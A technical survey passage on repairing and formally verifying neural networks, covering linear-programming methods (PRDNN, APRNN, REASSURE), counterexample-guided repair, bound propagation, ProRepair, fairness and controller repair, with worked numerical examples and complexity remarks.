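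If a network has a backdoor, the rule of three can still give a valid limit on errors for ordinary images, but that limit does not cover images with the trigger. Testing with known triggers helps only against those triggers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* cites a proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find.

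Results against adversarial perturbations similarly depend on the attack. SHARPEN's tests used the Fast Gradient Sign Method with two step sizes. This method changes the whole image in a single step based on the gradient. A high repair success rate therefore shows resistance only to that attack at those step sizes.

Sampling can still help if a proof covers the attacker's choice of trigger. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* describes a method by Pham and Sun that combines sampling with abstract interpretation, a technique that calculates limits on a network's outputs for a whole set of inputs at once. Their method certifies that no trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate, although the success rate itself is statistical.

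### When a rate is the right target

For some requirements, the operator cares about a rate. Group fairness, for example, compares averages over groups of people. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* lists demographic parity, a group fairness requirement, among the questions that call for "a proportion rather than a verdict". It notes that nobody has yet worked out how hard the counting versions of its verification problems are.

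Checking a statistical target still requires a large enough sample. Suppose a quarter of predictions are favourable and the operator wants to distinguish a gap of 0.7 percentage points between two groups from the 1-point limit in CARE's example. With separate random samples of each group, a margin of error of 0.3 points at 95% confidence requires about 160,000 people per group.

Average accuracy is also a rate by definition. Nobody can write down the set of all possible photographs of cats, so there is no complete property to prove, and held-out images are the natural test. When Sohn and colleagues use Arachne to shift a classifier's errors from a more important label to a less important one, counting errors measures what they set out to change. A rate can be enough when failures are rare, random and easy to correct. A rate is much harder to defend when a collision-avoidance rule is supposed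 to hold in every encounter.

A repair can succeed without a guarantee. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* compared its method, CARE, with the linear-programming method of Sotoudeh and Thakur on the same sampled ACAS Xu counterexamples. CARE removed 99.6% of the violations on average and the linear-programming method removed 97.4%, although only the linear-programming method guarantees its repairs for the inputs in its specification. One of the networks CARE repaired had no violations in the sample and may well satisfy its property everywhere. Running a verifier on the repaired network could determine whether it does.

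## Repair by linear programming: proofs for points and for whole regions

Repair methods based on linear programming encode the required property as constraints on the new weights, so any network they return provably satisfies it. A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities and minimize a linear quantity. Here the numbers are the changes to the weights, and the quantity is usually their total size. Solvers can find these changes in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

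A linear-programming solver either finds the smallest repair of the permitted form or proves that none exists, whereas a failed heuristic search leaves that question open. On one ACAS Xu network, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten flat, two-dimensional slices through the input set of Property 8 in 21 seconds, and proved that the repair holds for all of the infinitely many inputs on each slice. Fine-tuning on a sample from the same slices had not finished after 78 minutes, and the number of sampled points that the network got wrong rose from 3 to 181. An earlier exact method, by Goldberger and colleagues, had repaired only three points on this network after running for a few days.

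### Why a few points can settle a whole segment

A ReLU network is affine within a linear region, so within that region each linear inequality that defines the output set compares an affine function of the input with zero. An affine function takes its lowest value on a straight segment at one of the ends, and on a polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a box) at a corner, or vertex. An inequality that holds at every vertex of a polytope inside one linear region therefore holds throughout the polytope.

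This settles the segment from the previous section, where the operator needs class 0 for every input with x₁ = 2 and x₀ between 1.1 and 1.9. With the weight of −1.9 from the patch by Usman and colleagues, neuron N₂ switches off at x₀ = 1.424, and no other neuron changes state on the segment. The segment has two linear pieces, so three points are enough:

| Weight | Where the pieces meet | Lead of class 0 at 1.1 | Lead where the pieces meet | Lead at 1.9 |
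|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | 1.424 | −0.72 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| −2.0 | 1.333 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 3.90 |

The negative lead at 1.1 shows the failure. With a weight of −2.0, all three leads are positive, which proves the property for the whole segment.

Changing the weight to −2.0 moves the point where the pieces meet, so the check has to use the new point. The old point would have given the same result on this segment, but only by luck. In the one-input network of Sotoudeh and Thakur, doubling a weight moves a border from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Suppose the output must be at least −0.4 for every x from 0.25 to 1.5. A check of only the two ends and the old border would pass the changed network, which outputs −0.25 at x = 0.25, 0 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 1.5. But the network outputs −0.5 at the new border, and every input between 0.4 and 0.6 fails.

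This makes repair circular, because a linear program needs the vertices to choose the weights, but the weights determine where the vertices are. PRDNN, the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, avoids this by keeping the borders fixed. APRNN moves the borders out of the input set, and REASSURE leaves the original network unchanged and adds a correction to it.

### PRDNN: separating on/off decisions from values

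PRDNN replaces the network with a decoupled network, which contains two copies of the original, called the activation channel and the value channel. The activation channel runs as the original network did, but it is used only to determine which neurons are on. The value channel computes the output. If a neuron is on in the activation channel, its counterpart in the value channel outputs its own weighted sum, even if that sum is negative. If the neuron is off, the counterpart outputs zero. As long as both channels have the original weights, the decoupled network computes exactly the original function. PRDNN then changes the weights of a single layer, in the value channel only.

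For a given input, the on/off states no longer depend on the weights that PRDNN changes. The rest of the calculation is a chain of weighted sums, so the output is

N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ

where Δ is the list of weight changes and Jₓ contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to those weights. In an ordinary network this formula is only an estimate for small changes. In the decoupled network it is exact for changes of any size. It would stop being linear if two layers changed at once, because unknown changes would then multiply each other.

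In the paper's example, the one-input network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair should bring the output at 0.5 to between −1 and −0.8, and the output at 1.5 to between −0.2 and 0. The unknowns are Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the weights from the input to the three hidden neurons, and Δ₄ for the third neuron's constant. The conditions are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

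Δ₁ does not appear because its neuron is off at both inputs, and the third neuron is off at 0.5. The solution with the smallest total change is Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.133, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

Copying these weights into an ordinary network would break the repair. The third neuron would compute max(0, 2.133x − 1), which is positive at x = 0.5, so the output there would be about −0.73 instead of −0.8. The activation channel prevents this by keeping the border at x = 1. But the repaired function can jump at a border, whereas an ordinary ReLU network is always continuous. The decoupled network outputs about −1.6 just below x = 1 and about −0.47 just above it.

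For a finite list of inputs with linear conditions on the outputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that every network PRDNN returns meets all the conditions with the smallest possible change to the chosen layer. If PRDNN finds no solution, no change to that layer of the value channel can meet them all. The theorem also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, which the value channel replaces with the tangent line at the point the activation channel has reached. In a test with 752 photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, PRDNN tried to repair a SqueezeNet, reduced to nine labels, by changing one of ten layers at a time. It succeeded with seven layers, proved that no repair was possible with two, and ran out of time on one.

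### From a region to its key points

Changing the value channel does not move the network's borders, so PRDNN can compute all the vertices before it chooses any weights. It divides the property's input set along these borders and repairs the vertices of the resulting pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. It lists a vertex shared by two pieces once for each piece, with that piece's activation pattern, because the repaired function may be discontinuous there.

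Suppose that the one-input network must output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at 1 cuts this interval in two, which gives four key points:

| Key point | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.4 |
| 1, from the left | −0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ₂ ≤ −0.4 |
| 1, from the right | −0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ −0.4 |
| 1.5 | −0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ −0.4 |

The paper omits Δ₃ + Δ₄ from the condition at 1 from the right, but this does not affect its answer. The conditions at 0.5 and at 1 from the left force Δ₂ to be −0.2, and the other two conditions then hold without further changes. Changing one weight therefore provably makes the property hold on the whole interval.

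If the linear program has no solution, that rules out only repairs that leave the borders in place. For example, if the property were slightly stricter and the output had to stay between −0.7 and −0.4, the condition at 0.5 would require Δ₂ to be at least −0.2, and the condition at 1 from the left would require it to be at most −0.3. PRDNN would correctly report that this layer has no repair. Yet in an ordinary network, changing the third neuron's constant in the same layer from −1 to −0.5 would satisfy the property. The border would move to 0.5, and the output would be −0.5 everywhere from there on.

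On the segment from the NNrepair example, PRDNN would cut at the original border of 1.818. If it may change only the weight that Usman and colleagues changed, by an amount δ, the condition at x₀ = 1.1 is

−4.8 − 10.2δ > 0

so the new weight must be below about −1.971. The other key points demand less than this.

The theorem for regions is as strong as the one for points, but it requires a piecewise-linear activation function such as ReLU. The running time is polynomial in the number of key points, which can be very large.

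### APRNN: one activation pattern for the whole input set

A decoupled network needs special software to run it. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, which returns an ordinary network with the same layers as the original. APRNN adds conditions that keep every neuron in a single state throughout each specified polytope, so that no border crosses the polytope.

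APRNN requires every vertex of the polytope to have the same activation pattern as a reference input. At each vertex, a neuron's weighted sum must be at least zero if the neuron is on in that pattern and negative if it is off. In the first layer, this sum is an affine function of the input, so a condition that holds at the vertices holds throughout the polytope. The first layer's output is then also affine on the polytope, so the same argument applies to each later layer. The whole polytope therefore lies in one linear region, and checking the property at the vertices is enough to prove it for every point inside.

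To keep the conditions linear, each program changes the weights of only one layer, together with the constants of that layer and all later ones. APRNN can solve several programs in turn, using the earlier ones to remove borders from the polytope and the last one to correct the output.

Tao and colleagues illustrate this with another one-input network:

y = 0.5 max(0, −x) − 0.5 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, 0.5x) − 0.5

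One requirement is that y lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the two endpoints brings y to about 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, but y rises to 0.532 at x = 2, where the middle neuron switches on. APRNN first changes that neuron to max(0, 0.75x − 2.25), which stays at zero until x reaches 3, so the output on the interval becomes a straight line. A second linear program then adjusts the output layer so that the line runs from 0.1 to 0.4, and the requirement holds at every point on it.

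The theorem guarantees that any network APRNN returns satisfies the property on every specified polytope, provided that the operator can list the vertices and the output conditions are linear. APRNN runs in time polynomial in the number of vertices and the size of the network. A failure is less conclusive than it is for PRDNN, because APRNN might succeed with a different reference input or a different sequence of layers.

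APRNN needs an activation function with some straight pieces, but the rest can be curved. Hardswish, for example, is curved between −3 and 3 and straight elsewhere, so APRNN requires every weighted sum to fall outside that range. Tanh has no straight piece, and none of the three methods can prove a property over a region for a network that uses it.

In tests with 50 misclassified photographs at a time, APRNN repaired two image classifiers with 60 million and 144 million parameters. Each repair took between 32 and 61 minutes, while PRDNN ran out of memory. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, extends provable repair of a given list of images to vision transformers, again without changing the architecture.

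APRNN's best result on regions is the repair of an ACAS Xu network that has to satisfy five safety properties. Tao and colleagues divided the properties' input sets into 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and repaired the network on all of them in 102 seconds. Each simplex can have its own activation pattern, which is much less restrictive than a single pattern for all of them, but the patterns still constrain one another. If a neuron has to be on in one simplex and off in its neighbour, its weighted sum must be zero at every corner they share, so the border between on and off has to run along the shared face. Region-wise repair did not become routine with this subdivision. In later tests by Ma and colleagues, no earlier method repaired more than 8 of 36 cases of violated safety properties.

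### REASSURE: a patch for each failing region

REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, starts from a failing input and finds the linear region around it. Each neuron's state gives one linear inequality, and together these describe the region. A linear program then finds an affine patch p(x) = cx + d that brings the output into the allowed set throughout the region while keeping the patch's largest value there as small as possible.

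Adding p everywhere would change the network's other outputs, so REASSURE builds a support network g. It equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside, at a steepness set by a constant γ. REASSURE adds the following correction to the original output:

h(x) = max(0, p(x) + K g(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + K g(x) − K)

K is an upper bound on the size of p. Inside the region, g is 1, so the two Ks cancel and h equals p. Where g is 0, both terms are zero and the original output is unchanged. The combined network is still a continuous ReLU network.

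The paper's example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output f = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) must lie between 0 and 2. The network violates this bound only in the region where both neurons are on, and there f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. This region has four vertices: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 0.4). Checking them shows that the patch printed in the paper, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, is wrong, because it makes the output −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4). The patch 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ keeps the output within bounds at all four vertices, with values of 2, 2, 0.75 and 0.

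REASSURE can also avoid listing vertices. With the corrected patch, the output in the region is 2.5x₁ − 0.5. It cannot exceed 2 because x₁ is at most 1. It cannot fall below 0 because

2.5x₁ − 0.5 = 0.5(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + (2x₁ − x₂)

and both brackets are non-negative wherever the two neurons are on. The multipliers 0.5 and 1 thus prove the bound for every point in the region. Linear-programming duality guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever such a bound is true, so the program can treat them as extra unknowns and work with the region's inequalities instead of its corners. On HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired 87 failing regions in about 2.5 seconds. PRDNN needed 25 seconds just to list their vertices.

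According to its theorems, REASSURE always finds a patch, the repaired network satisfies the property, regions not touching a patched one keep their exact outputs, and neighbouring regions that satisfied the property still do. However, the proof of this last guarantee only shows that some sufficiently large γ exists. The paper leaves a method for calculating γ to future work, so an operator who picks a value cannot tell from the theorem whether it is large enough.

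For a property over a whole input set, the guarantee also assumes that the operator has supplied every failing region. If the failing inputs come from tests, a region where the tests found no failures gets no patch. Tao and colleagues consider it impractical to find all the failing regions in a large input set, and the REASSURE tool does not search for them. They also found that the guarantee can fail when two adjacent regions have different requirements, because the output on their common boundary may satisfy neither. The patches are also large, adding 164,851 parameters per repaired region to a digit classifier that started with 89,610.

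### Too many corners, too many regions

A box with n input variables has 2ⁿ vertices, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, 65,536 for 16 inputs and about 10²³⁶ for an image with 784 pixels. APRNN writes conditions for the neurons at each vertex. For one 16-dimensional input set, Ma and colleagues report a linear program with over a billion coefficients, which took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve.

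The number of vertices matters more than the number of dimensions. Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8, rotated each to seven angles between −30 and 30 degrees, and used the seven versions as the vertices of a polytope. APRNN repaired the network on all five polytopes in 59 seconds, although they lie in a 784-dimensional space. But each polytope contains only pixel-by-pixel blends of its seven vertex images. Blending an upright 8 with one rotated by 10 degrees does not produce an 8 rotated by 5 degrees, so the proof does not cover the angles in between. It also does not cover a box of small changes around any of the images.

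PRDNN has to list linear regions as well as vertices. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results that the number of regions typically grows like mⁿ, where m is the number of neurons and n is the dimension of the input set. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so mⁿ is 90,000 for a two-dimensional slice and 2.4 trillion for all five dimensions. Their tool for finding regions handles only one or two dimensions, so they repaired slices of Property 8 instead of its whole input set. The slices produced over 150,000 key points. Because the slices have no thickness, an input drawn at random from the full set would almost certainly lie outside all of them.

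### When the program has no solution

On the Property 8 slices, PRDNN found a repair only in the last layer and proved that changing any other single layer would not work. The fixed pattern can also exclude every repair, even for very few inputs. Tao and colleagues give the example of a one-input network that must output at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three inputs lie in one linear region, so the output at x = 3 is the average of the other two outputs. If those two meet their limits, the average is at most 0.45, so no repair can meet all three requirements while keeping the inputs in the same region.

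PRDNN therefore finds no solution. The REASSURE tool does not detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network. APRNN succeeded when Tao and colleagues gave the input 2.5 the activation pattern of 1.5, which lets a border fall between 2.5 and 3. But the linear program cannot choose the patterns, and the number of possible patterns doubles with every neuron. Repairing even a single layer of an ordinary ReLU network is NP-hard. Linear programming is fast because the patterns are fixed beforehand, and a poor choice of patterns can make it miss a repair that exists.

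All the conditions in a linear program must hold together, so it cannot express properties that offer alternatives. Property 8 permits either of two advisories, and the original form of Property 2 requires only that some other advisory score higher than "clear of conflict". For Property 8, Sotoudeh and Thakur required, at each key point, whichever permitted advisory the original network ranked higher. This excludes some acceptable repairs. Also, the vertex argument works only if all the corners of a linear piece have the same required advisory. If one corner requires a weak left turn and another a weak right turn, the network can output a third advisory halfway between them. The paper describes making this choice separately at each point and does not mention this condition.

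## Repair with a verifier in the loop

Linear-programming repair fixes the activation patterns in advance, so it can miss a repair that needs different ones. Verifier-based repair avoids this restriction by separating the search from the proof. Any method may propose new weights, including the gradient rankings and swarms used in heuristic repair, but the operator accepts a network only after a verifier has proved the property for the whole input set. A poor choice of neurons can therefore slow the search or make it fail, but cannot lead the operator to accept a network that violates the property.

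### Finding and removing counterexamples

Most of these methods run a loop known as counterexample-guided repair. The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. The repair step then changes the weights so that the network satisfies the property on this counterexample and all earlier ones. The verifier checks the new network, and the loop ends when no counterexample exists.

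The segment from the NNrepair example runs from x₀ = 1.1 to x₀ = 1.9, and every input on it must be in class 0. The patched weight of −1.9 corrects the input at 1.5, but a verifier would then return the worst input, x₀ = 1.1. If the repair step changes the weight to −1.98, class 0 leads by at least 0.096 everywhere on the segment, so the verifier proves the property and the loop ends after two corrections.

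Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the repair problem as

minimise J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set

Here θ is the list of weights and J measures what the repair should preserve, for example through the training loss or the distance from the old weights. The function s is zero or positive exactly when the output is allowed. The problem has one constraint for each input, so a region of inputs gives infinitely many constraints. Each round of the loop solves an easier version with only the constraints for the counterexamples found so far.

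If the solution to the easier version satisfies the whole property, it is also the best solution to the full problem, because adding constraints cannot lower the minimum of J. If the loop ends, it therefore produces the least disruptive repair and a proof that the property holds, provided that the repair step finds the minimum.

### Does the loop end?

For a finite input set, the loop must end because each round adds a new input to the list. For an infinite set, whether it ends depends on the model. Boetius and colleagues prove that it ends for linear models if the input set is a polytope and the output condition is linear, because the worst input can then always be found at one of the polytope's finitely many corners. They prove the same for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron on a box, under a mild assumption about which of several equally bad inputs the verifier returns.

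In one constructed case for neural networks with an unbounded input set, the counterexamples and the weights both grow without limit and the loop never ends. Practical cases such as ACAS Xu properties and robustness properties have bounded input sets, and whether the loop always ends for these is an open question. The argument about corners fails because a network's worst input can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change. The construction for unbounded sets fails too, because counterexamples in a bounded set cannot grow without limit.

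These results assume a verifier that always returns the worst input. Most available verifiers stop at the first counterexample, and the loop can then run forever even on a trivial model. Suppose the model is N(x) = θ − x, with x between 0 and 1, and its output must be at least 0. The correct repair is θ = 1. Suppose also that θ starts at 0 and each repair picks the smallest θ that satisfies the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2, each repair raises θ only to the latest counterexample. θ therefore never passes 1/2, even though every counterexample is valid. A verifier that returned the worst input would have returned x = 1 in the first round.

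This did not happen in the experiments. In a talk on the paper, Boetius and colleagues report that stopping at the first counterexample was faster in 97% of the ACAS Xu repairs and 86% of the repairs to a digit classifier. Looking for the worst input took fewer rounds in 79% and 56% of these cases, but each round took longer. Falsifiers, which search quickly for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, saved more time. On the digit classifier, a gradient-based falsifier was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found worse violations. The verifier then had to run only when the falsifier found no more counterexamples.

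A loop can also fail because its repair step is weak. Boetius and colleagues tested this on linear models for database indexing, where each input set is an interval and checking its two ends is enough to determine whether the property holds. They put both ends into a single quadratic program, which finds the best repair whenever one exists. With the tighter of two error limits, 72% of the models satisfied their specification after this repair. Two existing counterexample-guided methods, SpecRepair and Ouroboros, reached 58% and 30%, so they failed to find some possible repairs.

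### Proving a property with bounds

A complete verifier always reaches the right answer if it has enough time, while an incomplete verifier either proves the property or gives no answer. Ma and colleagues estimate that complete verifiers based on constraint solvers can handle networks with hundreds of neurons, and incomplete ones can handle around 100,000. Most incomplete verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates limits on each neuron's value from the limits on the previous layer.

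Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a small network whose inputs satisfy 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 8 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

Both weighted sums lie between −6 and 14, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 14. Substituting 14 for both neurons in the last line gives y ≥ −1.8. This bound is sound, meaning no input in the box can produce a lower output. But it is loose, because h₁ reaches 14 only at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, where h₂ is 2. The true minimum of y is −0.6, so a property requiring y ≥ −0.7 holds, but this bound cannot prove it.

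Better bounds keep track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. A ReLU whose weighted sum z can be negative or positive is not linear, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

kz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any k between 0 and 1. With l = −6 and u = 14, the upper line is 0.7z + 4.2. Substituting it for both neurons makes x₂ cancel out:

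y ≥ 0.16 − 0.14x₁

The lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.96, at x₁ = 8. This would prove that y is at least −1, but it is still too loose to prove that y is at least −0.7.

Splitting the box tightens the bounds because a smaller range for z leaves less room between the two lines. Cutting the range of x₁ at 4 raises the lowest bound to −0.75. After a second cut at 6, both neurons are always on wherever x₁ is 6 or more, so the bound there is exact and equals −0.6. The other two pieces have higher bounds, so three boxes are enough to prove the property. The choice of where to cut matters, since cutting x₂ at 0 first would have raised the lowest bound only to about −0.86.

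### How ProRepair works

ProRepair, the method of Ma and colleagues, combines bound propagation with gradient descent. It changes only the network's early layers, which turn the input into a list of numbers called features. The later layers turn the features into output scores. Linear-programming methods usually change these later layers, and Ma and colleagues argue that large changes there disturb the link between features and correct answers for many other inputs.

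For a single failing input, ProRepair first searches for a small box of good features, for which the later layers always give an allowed output. It starts with a box around the input's current features and uses bound propagation to calculate a linear lower bound for each output condition. If the bounds prove every condition for the whole box, the search ends. Otherwise, ProRepair moves the centre of the box to the point inside it where the sum of the bounds for the unproved conditions is highest, and tries again.

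Gradient descent then adjusts the early layers until the input's features fall inside the box. The target is the centre of the box, because the gradient towards the nearest edge would fade just before the features got inside. Any features within a distance r of the centre are inside the box, because it extends that far in every direction. The later layers have not changed, so the earlier proof still applies and the output is correct.

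A region needs more steps:

1. Bound propagation through the whole network gives linear lower bounds for the output conditions. ProRepair adds up those it could not prove and finds the input with the lowest total. This takes no search, because each input variable simply goes to one end of its range.
2. ProRepair runs the network on this input. If the output breaks the property, the input is a real counterexample, and ProRepair repairs it as a single point.
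3. It calculates the bounds again for the repaired network. If they prove the property everywhere, it returns the network.
4. Otherwise, it cuts each unproved box in half and starts again with the smaller boxes.

ProRepair decides where to cut by multiplying the width of each input variable's range by the size of its coefficients in the unproved bounds. In the small network above, x₁ scores 8 × 0.14 = 1.12 and x₂ scores 0, so ProRepair would cut along x₁, the more useful choice. The same network shows why step 2 is necessary. It needed no repair, but the bound was loose. At x₁ = 8, where the bound is lowest, the output is −0.6, which satisfies the property.

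ProRepair stops and reports failure once the number of boxes exceeds 10,000. Its theorem guarantees that any network it returns satisfies the property, but not that it will return one. Its failures are less informative than PRDNN's because they can mean that no repair exists, that gradient descent did not find one, or that the bounds were too loose to prove that a valid repair satisfies the property.

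### Region-wise results

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 ACAS Xu networks with their stricter version of Property 2, in which "clear of conflict" must have the best score. ProRepair repaired all 36, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds each, and finished with 22 to 445 pieces of the input set. APRNN repaired 8. It needs a single activation pattern on each piece, so they had divided the input set into more than 500 pieces for it. When ProRepair always cut the widest range instead of using its own score to choose each cut, it repaired 34 networks and needed more than twice as many pieces on average.

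On the ACAS Xu networks, some pieces were too hard for bound propagation, so ProRepair also called a complete verifier when the number of pieces reached 100 and each time that number doubled. The result therefore depends on these networks being small enough for exact analysis.

The 36 repaired networks provably satisfy the property, but a network that always advised "clear of conflict" would satisfy it too. Ma and colleagues report no accuracy for the repaired networks because there is no public test data, so it is unclear how much of the original networks' other behaviour the repairs preserved.

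Ma and colleagues did measure accuracy in their image experiments, where they let up to 16 pixels of a handwritten digit vary and required the correct label throughout the resulting box. With 16 pixels, APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by up to 20.13%. One of its 20 attempts had no solution and another ran out of memory. ProRepair finished in under a second and kept accuracy steady. With fewer than ten pixels, the maximum accuracy losses were much closer, at 1.28% for APRNN and 0.41% for ProRepair. Most of APRNN's difficulty comes from the number of corners of the box, which grows with the number of varying pixels.

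ProRepair also has limits. On colour images from CIFAR-10, it succeeded in all 50 attempts when 40 pixel values could vary, but in only 41 of 50 when 160 could. It also repaired 49 of 50 boxes in which each of the 784 pixels of a digit could vary by at most 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, such a box would contain no 8-bit image except the original, because neighbouring grey levels in 8-bit images are about 0.004 apart. Ma and colleagues identify the verifier as the main obstacle to repairing larger regions, and ProRepair handled more dimensions when they gave it a stronger one.

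### Using verification only to localise

Using a verifier does not by itself make a repair provable. VeRe, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, uses verification to guide fault localisation. According to Ma and colleagues, this makes localisation more precise when data are scarce, but VeRe still needs extra clean data and cannot guarantee that the repaired network satisfies the property.

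A proved diagnosis can still lead to a faulty repair, as in the segment example. With neuron N₂ switched off, class 0 leads by 2 + x₀, which is positive on the whole segment, so every failure there depends on N₂. The patch with the weight of −1.9 adjusts a connection into N₂, yet the lower end of the segment still fails. The proof covers the role of N₂ in the original failures but not the effect of the new weight, which can only be verified by checking the network after its last change.

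### What other verifier-based methods prove

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents nRepair, a method that proves the property separately for different parts of the input set. nRepair uses DeepPoly, a verifier based on bound propagation, and splits the input set wherever DeepPoly fails to prove the property. When it cannot split a piece further, it finds a counterexample there, ranks the neurons by the gradient of the violation and sets the highest-ranked neuron's output to a new constant. It repeats this until DeepPoly proves the property for that piece. The repaired system is a set of modified networks with a gate that sends each input to the network for its piece.

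nRepair thus uses the same kind of localisation as Arachne but with a proof at the end. On ACAS Xu it changed about three neurons per piece and repaired 98.46% of the pieces, averaged over 36 cases. In four of those cases, at least one piece remained unrepaired, so the property was not proved for the whole input set. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when an input from such a piece arrives. They used the original, weaker version of Property 2, so their results are not directly comparable with ProRepair's.

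When Dong and colleagues applied locally repaired versions of their largest digit classifier to all images without the gates, the networks kept only about 66% of the original accuracy on average. On ACAS Xu, with the gates in place, the repaired networks matched the originals' answers on 97.5% of sampled inputs that had satisfied the property before repair. Verification took 99.98% of the running time.

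*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* describes PatchPro, which proves that the label stays correct in a neighbourhood around each listed image. PatchPro leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small patch network for each neighbourhood, whose output it adds to the original scores. The training loss is DeepPoly's upper bound on how far any wrong label's score could exceed the right label's. Once the loss reaches zero, this bound proves that the label is correct throughout the neighbourhood. For images outside the listed neighbourhoods, PatchPro uses a heuristic to choose existing patches, and no proof covers the result. If training runs out of rounds, PatchPro still returns a network, marked as having no guarantee, whereas ProRepair would return nothing.

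ProF, the method of Ma, Xuan and colleagues, proves individual fairness in a neighbourhood around each person in a repair set. This neighbourhood contains everyone who differs from that person only in protected features, such as gender, and it can also allow small differences in other features. ProF requires the network to give everyone in a neighbourhood the same decision, so it need not compare people in pairs.

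Gradient descent first shrinks the range of features that each neighbourhood can produce. A solver then changes the last layer. The decision may be either favourable or unfavourable, as long as it is the same across the whole neighbourhood. An ordinary linear program cannot express this choice, so ProF uses a mixed-integer linear program, in which a variable that must be 0 or 1 represents the choice for each neighbourhood. Such programs can take exponential time to solve.

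Loose bounds make ProF's repairs larger than necessary. Suppose the small network from the bounds example has to give a favourable decision, y ≥ 0, for every input in its box. If both output weights change equally, moving them from −0.1 to −0.0625 is enough. To prove the result with linear bounds, the repair has to move them to about −0.051, and with simple intervals to about −0.036. Looser bounds thus make the repair discard more of what the network had learned. In the extreme case, the repair sets all the weights in the last layer to zero, and the network is provably fair but useless because it gives everyone the same decision.

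The guarantee covers only the listed neighbourhoods. On the full data sets, Ma, Xuan and colleagues measured an average reduction in unfairness of 95.93%, compared with 71.44% for the best competing method. This test result is good evidence that the repair generalises, but it is not a proof.

ReachECO, presented in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), repairs controllers, whose decisions affect the inputs they receive next. A car may not have hit anything yet but already be going too fast to avoid a collision, so correcting the last decision before the crash is too late. For each control step, ReachECO calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach. If a set includes an unsafe state, ReachECO works backwards until it finds a step at which a different action would let the system continue safely. A solver then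 looks for one controller that satisfies all the constraints found in this way.

The controllers in this study divide the possible states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. Kresse and colleagues can therefore prove that ReachECO terminates, while termination remains an open question for ordinary networks on bounded regions. ReachECO returns either a controller or "unknown". A returned controller is provably safe for a fixed number of steps, or for all time if the set of reachable states stops growing. The proof covers only the starting states and equations of motion in the specification, so it may not hold for a real vehicle that behaves differently.

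One controller for a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. By the rule of three, a result like this means the accident rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells and proved the new controller safe after 42 seconds. It is unclear whether the old controller was dangerous in rare situations or the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove it safe.

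A patch can also produce a network that the verifier does not support. In a cruise-control experiment, Kresse and colleagues used a verifier to find failures in a ReLU controller, then added a REASSURE patch. The verifier did not support the patched architecture, so they could not check the combined system.

### How hard the problem is in principle

Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. A property can be easy to refute given the right activation pattern, because a linear program can search the corresponding linear region for a counterexample. Proving the property requires ruling out counterexamples in every region, which *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* lists as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

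Repair adds a search for new weight values around the verifier's own search. The paper therefore places repair with few changed weights on a finite grid in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. An ideal guesser could pick the weights and their new values, and one call to an exact verifier would then determine whether the repair works. This is an upper bound on the difficulty, and the matching lower bound is still a conjecture.

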